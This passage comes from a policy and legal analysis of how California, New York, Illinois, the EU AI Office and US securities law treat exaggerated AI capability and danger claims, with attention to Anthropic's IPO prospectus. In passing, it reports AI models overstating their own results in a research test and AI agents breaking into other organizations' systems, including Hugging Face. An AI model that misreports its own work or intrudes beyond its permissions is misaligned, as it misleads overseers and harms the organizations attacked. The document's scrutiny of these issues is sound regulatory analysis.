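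*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while government bodies verify what the companies say. SB 53 does not require state tests, so California so far mostly trusts the companies.

The 10^26 threshold may also leave out many important models. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less computation than that. If his figures include all the later training that SB 53 counts, those models are not frontier models under the law, and it does not require Anthropic to publish risk summaries for them. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but it could stop. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition.

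California added two laws about assessors on September 9, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed them. OpenAI announced its support for both the same day, too late to affect their passage. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by January 1, 2028, how an organization can qualify as an independent verifier. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers do not have to use one. A verifier may take money from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the verifier's annual report to the state describes its methods and funding.

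AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from January 1, 2029, bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. If an auditor finds in 2029 that a developer overstated a model's score, the developer's managers will find out, but neither of these laws requires anyone to tell its shareholders.

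#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates a rulemaking office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The office could use its rules to make companies' reports easier to compare, but the statute leaves testing to developers.

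Illinois is the first state to require an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that, from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept payment that depends on the audit's result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

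The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. If the developer commits in its framework to 100 attempts at each hacking task and its staff run only ten, a competent auditor should notice. But a developer that commits to only ten attempts at an easy task can pass the audit with a test that provides very little evidence.

#### The European Union

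EU regulators have the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and order corrective measures, including withdrawing a model from the market. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and that companies can be fined for giving the office misleading information.

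The office can ask for the same access that a developer's own employees have, including to source code and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do, which prevents the company from learning the test and preparing its model for the next one. When appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous year.

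With this access, the office could check a claim about a model's hacking skills more thoroughly than any investor. But it would be looking for violations and systemic risks, and its experts must keep what they learn confidential. Christoph also says the office has too few staff for the job and that there are even fewer qualified evaluators.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that it did so because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. In November the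 European Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts to advise the office on embedded evaluations, so the office was still working out how to use some of its powers.

### Does California ban exaggerated danger?

SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest belief with no reasonable basis would not be enough.

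Legislators seem to have been thinking mainly of hidden danger, since they stressed in the law's findings the need to alert the public to serious risks. But the law's wording isn't limited to false statements that understate risk. Suppose a developer tells reporters that its current model has designed a new nerve agent capable of killing thousands, when its scientists know that the design doesn't work. That is a false statement about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general could sue over it.

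Amodei's forecast about a botnet would be a much harder case. The damage he described far exceeds the law's threshold of $1 billion from a single incident, but the clause concerns a developer's own frontier models, and he was predicting what a future swarm of agents, not necessarily Anthropic's, might do. He also gave his reasons publicly, which helps him show good faith. The attorney general would probably need internal messages showing that he did not believe the forecast or had no reasonable grounds for it.

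The clause does not cover ordinary capability claims, such as an inflated figure for the share of customer complaints a company's assistant can settle, because they are not statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not count a fall in share value as property damage, so investors' losses cannot make an event count as a catastrophe.

Even a clear violation would cost little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Only the attorney general can seek it, so a misled investor could not sue under the clause. Davis Polk notes that New York also bans certain false or misleading statements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar ban in Illinois with its own good-faith exception, and Levi and colleagues report that penalties there can reach $3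 million for repeat violations.

Employees' reports may be the best way to enforce SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects staff who assess or manage safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. A tester who knew that executives were exaggerating a danger would have the same protection for reporting them as one who knew they were hiding it.

The ban could also discourage honest warnings. A developer must publish certain documents, but the clause does not penalize an executive for declining to discuss catastrophic risk in an interview. A cautious lawyer might well recommend silence, and the public would then hear fewer warnings, both honest and exaggerated.

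### When one test serves regulators and investors

Safety testers and investors worry about opposite mistakes. If a tester wrongly concludes that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, people may die, so testers push the model as hard as they can and treat doubtful cases as dangerous. An investor loses money if the model is worse than its scores suggest, so would rather treat doubtful cases as failures.

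When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, the model sometimes refused a task. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task (Martino Lena, 2026, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Martino Lena considers this defensible but says OpenAI was choosing whether to risk overstating the model's abilities or understating them.

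If a hypothetical model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25, it scores 65 percent when refusals count as successes and 40 percent when they count as failures. Its true ability lies between the two. A safety regulator is right to plan for 65 percent, but an investor who treats 65 percent as proven skill will overrate the model.

Repeated attempts cause a larger distortion. A model that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). The higher figure matters for a cyberattack, since an attacker can try 50 times and needs only one success. A customer who wants the model to prepare invoices would see it fail 19 times out of 20. A developer could report both numbers honestly, but it would mislead investors if it copied the 92 percent from its safety report into a sales presentation without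 explaining the 50 attempts.

One test can serve both groups when the ability it measures is dangerous and commercially valuable, and when an independent tester publishes how often the model succeeded and under what conditions. AISI's report on its test of Mythos Preview, for example, gave the success rate and the conditions, including the absence of defenders. A government could use the report to judge the threat from the model, and a security company could use it to judge whether the model was worth buying. Tests of how well models do AI research could serve both purposes too.

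Safety law does much less to check claims about office work, on which a large part of Anthropic's valuation depends. None of these laws requires anyone to test whether Claude can keep a company's accounts without constant checking. A model might be poor at that and still be dangerous in a hacker's hands, so an investor could not judge its bookkeeping from a safety report, even an excellent one.

Even a good test may not expose exaggerated claims if its results are secret. Regulators have good reasons to keep some details of biological and hacking tests secret, because publishing them could help attackers. But they could often publish the success rate without those details. If they withhold both, investors know only that someone tested the model.

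Standards that companies write for themselves can also make their claims hard to compare. Suppose one developer gives a model its highest danger rating if it completes a network attack once in ten attempts, while another requires nine in ten. Both can truthfully announce that their model received the highest rating, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the models were about equally capable. Martino Lena argues that the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act, leaves many such choices to the companies. She proposes that regulators keep a public list of where developers make these judgments, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them.

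Testers also need access and money from the companies they test. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't mean METR's findings were wrong, but an evaluator that can't afford its next investigation without a developer's help has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

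Regulators with confidential access could compare what a company tells different audiences, which investors cannot do. If a company told the AI Office that AI was barely speeding up its research but told investors that the research had become twice as fast, the office could ask which statement was true. The office can fine companies for misleading answers, so giving conflicting accounts would be a real risk for the company.

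### Do the rules protect the leading companies?

Because the state laws exempt small companies from their heaviest duties, they could put the greatest burden on companies that are about to become serious competitors. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a small start-up pays nothing and the expense is minor for Anthropic, but a challenger that has just reached $600 million in revenue pays more than 8 percent of it. This version of the capture argument fits the state laws better than the usual one, in which every company pays the same for its audits.

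The leaders also already do much of what the rules require. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) made a similar point about OpenAI's requests in September. Once the law requires a framework, a developer can tell customers and investors that it complies, and some of them may think the state has approved the model. SB 813 tries to prevent this by requiring the agency to state publicly that it does not endorse any AI system.

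Several bills also became weaker in California's legislature. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments to SB 53 added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential. A California Assembly committee recorded that industry groups including TechNet had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

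California's 2026 laws on assessors were also weakened before they passed. According to a later California Assembly analysis, the July version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law has no such commission. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, and its registration rules start two years later than first planned.

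Each of these changes makes outsiders less likely to discover an exaggerated claim and report it publicly. The companies may not have asked for all of them, since legislators also weaken bills to save money or win votes. But the pattern fits a form of capture in which companies accept regulation but get the parts most likely to embarrass them removed.

The small number of experts adds to the suspicion. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discloses both moves. California would struggle to find people who understand frontier models but have never worked with a company that builds them.

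OpenAI's record on regulation supports both sides. It asked for licensing in 2023 but later opposed SB 53 at first. Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the leading AI companies had largely moved from asking for regulation to projecting confidence and talking about competition with China. A company that wanted rules mainly to burden its rivals should still have wanted them in 2025, unless it thought the new administration would never agree. Lehane said in September 2026 that a recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some bills it had previously declined to endorse.

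Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* gives a more commercial explanation. With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI was lobbying states to pass safety laws that the industry could accept. Yet Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who has often criticized the company, was pleasantly surprised that it endorsed Illinois's law, which requires audits.

The best reply to the capture argument is that the heaviest duties fall on the companies that supposedly wanted them. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the revenue threshold, and a rival that trains good models with less than 10^26 operations is not covered by these laws. Illinois can also charge the large developers for administering its law. The $50 million figure for annual compliance is probably much too high, since few companies would spend that much each year to avoid penalties of $1 million to $3 million. If compliance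 cost $2 million a year, the challenger with $600 million in revenue would spend a third of one percent of its revenue on it.

Rules that are too weak to expose exaggerated claims usually won't drive out competitors either. Such rules can still help the leading companies if legislators think the problem has been dealt with and don't pass anything stronger. From 2028, the audits in Illinois will provide some evidence of whether regulation exposes exaggeration. Investors will have a new way to catch it if the published reports name the tests that a developer skipped or misreported, but they will learn very little if the redactions leave only a statement that the developer substantially complied.

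## What does securities law require a company to say about its AI?

Unlike the state safety laws, securities law covers whatever a company tells investors, whether about hacking or bookkeeping. A serious falsehood in a prospectus can cost billions. Most enforcement comes after the shares are sold, when investors who lost money sue over false or misleading statements.

As of May 2026, the SEC had no disclosure rules specific to AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026). AI developers follow the same rules as other companies, and some of those rules date from 1933.

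### What must go into the prospectus

Regulation S-K is the SEC's numbered list of what companies must put in their filings. Item 101 requires a company to describe its business, including its products, its competition and the progress of new products, as far as these are material. An AI developer must therefore explain what it sells and roughly what it is working on, but it does not have to publish a benchmark score or an error rate. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) revised the item to leave more to each company's judgment.

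Item 105 requires a company to discuss its risk factors, meaning the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky. The discussion must be in plain English and come near the front of the prospectus, as FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* shows. National Law Review quotes the SEC's hope that the 2020 wording would reduce generic risk factors that any company could copy.

Item 303 is the closest thing to a duty to admit that a product is weak. It requires managers to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. Suppose a developer's largest customers are leaving because its model keeps getting invoices wrong. If managers can see that next year's revenue will probably fall as a result, they must tell investors.

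Rule 408 requires a company to add any further material information needed to keep the required statements from misleading readers. For example, a company might truthfully report in its prospectus that its AI assistant settles nine in ten customer complaints. If employees rewrite a third of the assistant's answers before customers see them, the company should mention that too.

#### What counts as material

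The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders needed to know before voting on a takeover. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. Few investors would care if a developer reported a test score of 90 percent when the true figure was 89.5. They might care if the developer also claimed in its prospectus that the model led its rivals, and its lead was only that half point.

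Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote the opinion, also worried that a low threshold would make companies bury shareholders in trivial information. Atkins cites that passage in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* to support his campaign for shorter filings.

Many statements about AI concern events that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had falsely denied being in merger talks, the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A 2 percent chance of an accident that would cost a developer $300 billion has an average cost of $6 billion, about a third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. So a company can have good reason to disclose a remote risk of catastrophe in its prospectus even if its managers do not expect one.

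### Who can sue, and what they must prove

Investors have three main routes.

| | Section 11 | Section 12(a)(2) | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement | The prospectus and the spoken pitch | Any statement connected with trading in the shares |
| Possible plaintiffs | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | Buyers in the offering, against whoever sold to them | Anyone who bought or sold |
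| Possible defendants | The company, its directors, those who signed, underwriters and named experts | Whoever sold the shares or solicited the sale | Whoever made the statement |
| Fault | None needed for the company; the others must prove they were careful | The seller must prove reasonable care | The investor must prove intent or, in most courts, recklessness |

Section 11 of the Securities Act is the harshest provision for a company that has just gone public. Buyers can sue if any part of the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that it needed (U.S. Code, *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*). They usually don't have to show that they read it. The company can't use honest mistake as a defense, and the Supreme Court has described its liability as "virtually absolute, even for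 innocent misstatements" (*Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston*, 1983).

That matters for AI developers, whose models sometimes overstate their own results, as they did in Epoch's research test. If an employee copied a model's inflated result into a prospectus in good faith, the company could be liable under Section 11 but would probably not have committed fraud.

One practical obstacle is that buyers must show their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). In most IPOs, a lock-up keeps other shares off the market for months, so buyers can easily trace their shares to the offering. Anthropic let its staff sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, so people who bought on the exchange may have trouble showing that theirs came from the offering. People who bought from the underwriters at $83 don't have this problem.

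Buyers must also sue within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the falsehood, and no more than three years after the offering. For Anthropic, the last possible deadline is November 2029.

#### The due diligence defense

Directors and underwriters can escape liability under Section 11 if they prove that they investigated reasonably, had reasonable grounds to believe the statements and did believe them. Reasonable means what a prudent person would do in managing their own property. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the court held that underwriters must make some reasonable attempt to verify what a company tells them. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, went bankrupt soon after selling bonds to the public with a prospectus that overstated its business. The underwriters' lawyer had asked the right questions but accepted the managers' answers without reading the contracts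 that would have contradicted them.

By that standard, a bank that reads "90 percent on test X" in a draft prospectus should at least ask for the test records.

The law is more lenient about passages that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts. Underwriters do not have to investigate these passages themselves, provided they have no reasonable grounds to disbelieve them. In the 2004 WorldCom case, a federal judge ruled that underwriters lose this protection if they ignore warning signs that the audited figures are wrong.

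A developer could in principle name an outside evaluator as an expert on its model's performance, but the evaluator would have to consent and would then be liable for its own part of the registration statement. Few nonprofits could afford that liability in an offering as large as Anthropic's, which may be one reason evaluators are not named as experts. Quoting a government report might be easier, since the law treats official documents about as leniently as experts' work. AISI's evaluations might qualify if courts accept a British agency as an official source.

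#### The spoken pitch, and fraud

Section 12(a)(2) also covers oral statements, so an executive who exaggerates at a roadshow meeting can create liability. A buyer who wins the suit can return the shares and recover the price with interest.

Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, has the widest reach. It covers blog posts and interviews as well as filings, if investors can be expected to trade on them. But a private plaintiff has to prove much more, including that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless, that the plaintiff relied on the statement, and that the falsehood caused the loss. Since *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the complaint must set out facts that make guilty intent at least as plausible as an innocent explanation, usually before investors can demand the company's internal messages.

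In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue a company under Rule 10b-5(b) for leaving information out only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. They therefore could not sue a listed developer under that rule merely for saying nothing about how well its model does bookkeeping.

### If the shares fell from $83 to $60

In an invented case, Anthropic's registration statement contains a badly inflated test score, outside testers expose it, and the shares are worth $60 when investors sue. Section 11 damages start from the price the investor paid, capped at the $83 offering price. The court then subtracts the shares' value at the time of the suit, or the price the investor sold them for.

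| What the investor did | Starting damages per share |
|---|---|
| Paid $83 and still holds | $23 |
| Paid $97 and still holds | $23 |
| Paid $75 and still holds | $15 |
| Paid $83 and sold at $70 before the suit | $13 |
| Paid $83 and sold at $75 after the suit began | $8 |
| Paid $83 and sold at $50 after the suit began | $23 |

The second investor, who paid about the first day's closing price, lost $37 a share but cannot recover the first $14, because damages don't cover any amount paid above the offering price.

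Defendants can reduce these amounts by proving that other things caused part of the fall. If they show that a general drop in technology shares accounts for $8 of the $23, and a rival's price cut for another $5, the investor recovers $10. If nobody can explain $4 of that $10, the defendants still pay it under Section 11 because they bear the burden of proof. Under Rule 10b-5, the investor would have to prove that the falsehood caused that $4 of the fall.

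The offering covered 1,127 million shares, including the underwriters' option. Damages of $23 a share would total about $25.9 billion, and damages of $10 a share about $11.3 billion. Actual payouts would be lower, since many buyers sold early or could not trace their shares, and most such cases settle. Each defendant is generally liable for the whole amount. However, an underwriter normally owes no more than the total price of the shares it sold to the public, and outside directors who did not know of the falsehood usually owe only their portion of the damages.

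### Which sentences can be false?

Four typical sentences about AI show how much depends on the wording.

#### "Our most capable model"

This statement is probably puffery. It doesn't mention any measure of capability, and readers expect a company to praise its newest product. A judge would very likely dismiss a lawsuit based only on it.

Vague praise becomes riskier when managers know it is wrong. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), a clothing retailer told investors its inventory was in good shape. According to the complaint, managers knew the warehouses held large amounts of outdated stock. An appeals court let the case go ahead. An AI developer might face a similar lawsuit if it praised a new model after its own tests showed that an older one performed better at nearly everything.

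A specific comparison is easier to disprove. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of an executive who says the company's televisions have the highest resolution available. That statement is false if a competitor sells a sharper one, even if the executive sincerely believed it.

#### "Scored 90% on test X"

This is a fact. If the model scored 80, Section 11 applies even if the error was honest.

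A score that is true but flattering is harder to judge. The model may have had 50 attempts at each question or seen the answers in training. A plaintiff would argue that leaving this out made the score misleading, and the result would depend on what investors normally assume about such scores. Describing the test setup next to the score takes little effort and largely protects the company, so an investor may wonder why a company chose not to do it.

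#### "Could become dangerous"

A statement that an event could happen is hard to disprove, but it can mislead if the event has already happened. A federal judge in New York compared such a statement to warning a hiking companion about a possible ditch when you know the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

This point was central to two cases against technology companies. In 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. An appeals court in California revived the investors' lawsuit in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, although the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The same court let the case against Facebook proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed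 to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Another appeals court had taken a view more favorable to companies in a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoning that risk factors are meant to describe future harm, not present problems.

OpenAI may face this question when it publishes its prospectus. If it warned only that its agents could attack other companies, investors could object that the agents had already attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that everyone already knew about the attack, so mentioning it would not have changed the total mix of information. Describing the attack in the prospectus would be safer.

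#### "Will automate research by 2028"

Courts generally treat predictions as opinions, and an honest opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. In *Omnicare*, the leading case, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the government later alleged that some involved kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that such an opinion can still lead to liability if the speaker doesn't believe it, if it contains a false fact, or if it misleads by leaving out something about its basis. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful implies that it has made some serious inquiry, and readers would feel misled to learn that it had never asked a lawyer.

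A developer that forecasts automated research by 2028 is therefore not liable just because people are still doing the research in 2029. It might be liable if its scientists had told managers to expect 2032 and the prospectus did not mention this.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forecasts. Investors generally cannot sue a listed company over a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded IPOs from this protection because new companies have no record against which investors can check their promises. A forecast in Anthropic's first annual report can therefore have more protection than the same forecast had in its prospectus.

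Companies going public have to rely on older protections. An SEC rule from 1979 shields forecasts in filings if the company made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Courts also apply a doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings beside a forecast can keep it from being misleading. The best-known example concerns bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus said the partnership believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but the casino did not. In 1993 an appeals court ruled against the bondholders because the prospectus had warned in detail about the ways the casino could fail.

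### Does any rule catch exaggerated danger?

As worded, the rules cover any material falsehood, including one that makes a company look worse than it is. But investors can recover only if the falsehood cost them money, and exaggerating a danger can raise or lower the share price.

If the warning lowers the share price, people who buy afterward pay less and have no losses to recover. Shareholders who sold because of the warning could sue under Rule 10b-5, but people whom it kept from buying cannot. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), a trading-stamp company had to offer cheap shares to retailers under an antitrust settlement. One retailer declined and later claimed that the company had deliberately made the prospectus too pessimistic so that it could sell the rejected shares to the public at a higher price. The Supreme Court did not decide whether that was true, but held that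 only people who had actually bought or sold shares could sue.

Burry's theory is that apparent danger raises a company's share price by making its product look powerful. If he is right, people who buy the shares lose money when the market learns that the product is weaker than it looked. They would have a good case if a developer's prospectus said its unreleased model could take over a bank's network without help, when the model had failed every time the developer tried it.

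Investors would have a weak case if they sued over a prospectus that says future models could take over banks' networks. The company would reply that it was only warning them, and to win they would have to persuade a judge that reasonable investors read a risk factor as a boast. They would probably need internal documents showing that managers did not believe the warning or were hiding evidence against it. The SEC could bring such a case more easily because it doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money, but it has little reason to pursue companies for being too careful.

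Company lawyers therefore have more reason to include a risk than to leave it out. Leaving one out can cost billions, while an unnecessary warning adds only a paragraph. According to Lowenstein Sandler, well-drafted risk factors also help defend a company's forecasts in court. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risk factors, whereas SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. Cautious lawyers would recommend many of these warnings whatever executives believed, so the warnings are weak evidence either that Anthropic is sincere or that it is hyping its products.

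Rules elsewhere differ on warnings and forecasts. The European Union comes closest to restricting excessive warnings. Under its Prospectus Regulation, risk factors must be material and specific to the company, and an amendment bans those that are generic or serve only as disclaimers. Since June 2026 the EU has also limited most share prospectuses to 300 pages, with some exclusions. The United Kingdom gives companies more legal protection for forecasts than the United States does. Since January 2026, investors suing over a clearly labeled forecast in a UK prospectus, even for an IPO, have had to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless. Hong Kong relies more on banks. A company listing there must appoint a sponsor, which has to investigate the company before the listing and question what its managers and experts say, and the regulator can fine a sponsor that does this badly.

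### The SEC's position on AI

In June 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews filings, described how his staff assessed companies' statements about AI. They checked whether a company had defined what it meant by AI, described its own use of AI rather than copying standard language, and had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. This was staff practice, not a new rule. Investors in a frontier developer would mainly want the company to meet the last criterion, a reasonable basis for its claims.

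On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend firmer guidance on AI disclosure, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The committee wanted companies to define AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report material uses of it internally and in consumer products. It said existing disclosures were too inconsistent to compare, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee's draft, excerpted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), proposed fitting the guidance into existing disclosure items, including Items 101 and 303.

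These proposals seem designed mainly for companies that use AI. A bank that follows them would tell shareholders where it uses chatbots. Anthropic would have to describe products that its prospectus already describes. The proposals would not require any company to publish its AI's success rate.

Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* quotes him as saying that "investors can rely on our current principles-based rules". In a speech the following March, summarized in Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026), he again preferred the ordinary materiality test to an AI checklist, but noted that the SEC had acted against exaggerated claims. The SEC's head of enforcement has said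 that staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

Atkins has a point about checklists, since a rule requiring scores on particular benchmarks would be out of date within a year or so, once the best models scored close to the maximum. A rule about how companies report the scores they choose to publish would last longer. It could require them to disclose the test setup, the number of attempts and who ran the test. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, such as systematic model failures and errors that force a company to compensate many customers, which would inform investors about a model's failures as well as its best scores.

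The SEC is moving toward requiring less disclosure. In May 2026 it proposed letting large new companies avoid some of its strictest reporting requirements for up to five years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026). Its November proposal to revise Regulation S-K concerns executives' pay and would not change the rules on products and risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

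Atkins has also suggested protecting companies from lawsuits over failing to report how highly publicized events affect them (Corso (2026), in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*). The idea was still conceptual in February, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reported that Nasdaq wants the SEC to go further and declare that risk factors are only about the future. That could undermine lawsuits like the ones against Alphabet and Facebook. A developer might then warn that its agents could attack other companies without having to disclose that they already had. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued that even when a risk is common to many companies, investors most need to know how each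 one is exposed.

#### Arbitration

A procedural change may matter most for liability. Until September 2025, companies that wanted to send shareholders' claims to private arbitration feared that the SEC would hold up their IPOs. The SEC then announced in *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers* (2025) that arbitration clauses would no longer affect its decision on whether to let an IPO proceed, as long as the company disclosed them. It acknowledged that the clauses could remove some investors' financial incentive to sue.

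SpaceX was the first major company to use the policy in an IPO, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). The law professor Mohsen Manesh explained its bylaws in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). Fraud claims under Rule 10b-5 go to arbitration, while claims under Sections 11 and 12 go to a Texas business court. Shareholders may not bring claims as a group in either forum, and this ban also protects the underwriters. Manesh thinks the ban is legally weaker for the Section 11 and 12 claims, because the Securities Act voids any agreement to waive its protections.

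An investor with 100 shares and the full $23 a share in damages would have a claim worth $2,300. Proving that a test score was inflated would take expert witnesses who charge far more than that, so hardly anyone would sue alone. Class actions solve this by combining thousands of small claims. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* puts class settlements in 2024 at $3.7 billion and the amount investors recovered through SEC enforcement at $345 million. Labaton represents investors in such cases, so it has an interest in preserving class actions.

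Buyers of Anthropic's stock are probably better protected than buyers of SpaceX's. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware (cover of *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A 2025 change to Delaware corporate law effectively rules out mandatory arbitration of these claims (Mondaq, *SEC issues policy statement on mandatory arbitration provisions*). SpaceX had to move to Texas before its bylaws could require arbitration. Any other AI developer could do the same before it goes public.

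## What did Anthropic's prospectus tell investors?

Amodei could, without much legal risk, warn in an essay that AI agents might take over the internet. Anthropic's prospectus is a stricter test of such claims because the company is liable for any material falsehood in it. In the filing of October 26, 2026, and its amendments, Anthropic still warned of catastrophe, but in milder terms than Amodei uses. It also described some incidents in enough detail that someone could disprove the account if it were false. The capability claims that investors discussed most were sales figures and sweeping forecasts.

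### What Anthropic said AI can do

*Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" and predicting an "age of miracles". Anthropic listed benefits ranging from shorter lines at driver's license offices to a possible cure for cancer. In a letter to shareholders, the founders wrote that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", as Ortutay reported. All this is puffery. Anthropic's lawyers had little reason to cut the "age of miracles" prediction, because nobody can prove it false.

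A draft that Reuters saw in September contained a bolder forecast, that AI would transform the global economy more than industrialization, electricity and the internet had. The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) quoted the Reuters report in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* and argued that the IPO implied even more, because it made sense only to someone who believed that Anthropic was about to win a race to "godlike" superintelligence. His argument goes too far, because several technology companies were already worth more than $1.5 trillion without having built superintelligence, and Anthropic could justify its price by doing a large share of the world's office work.

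The measured claims are about customers. In the 12 months to September 30, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900 percent. This measure compares what customers spend now with what the same customers spent earlier, usually a year before. At 900 percent, a group that used to pay $100,000 now pays $900,000.

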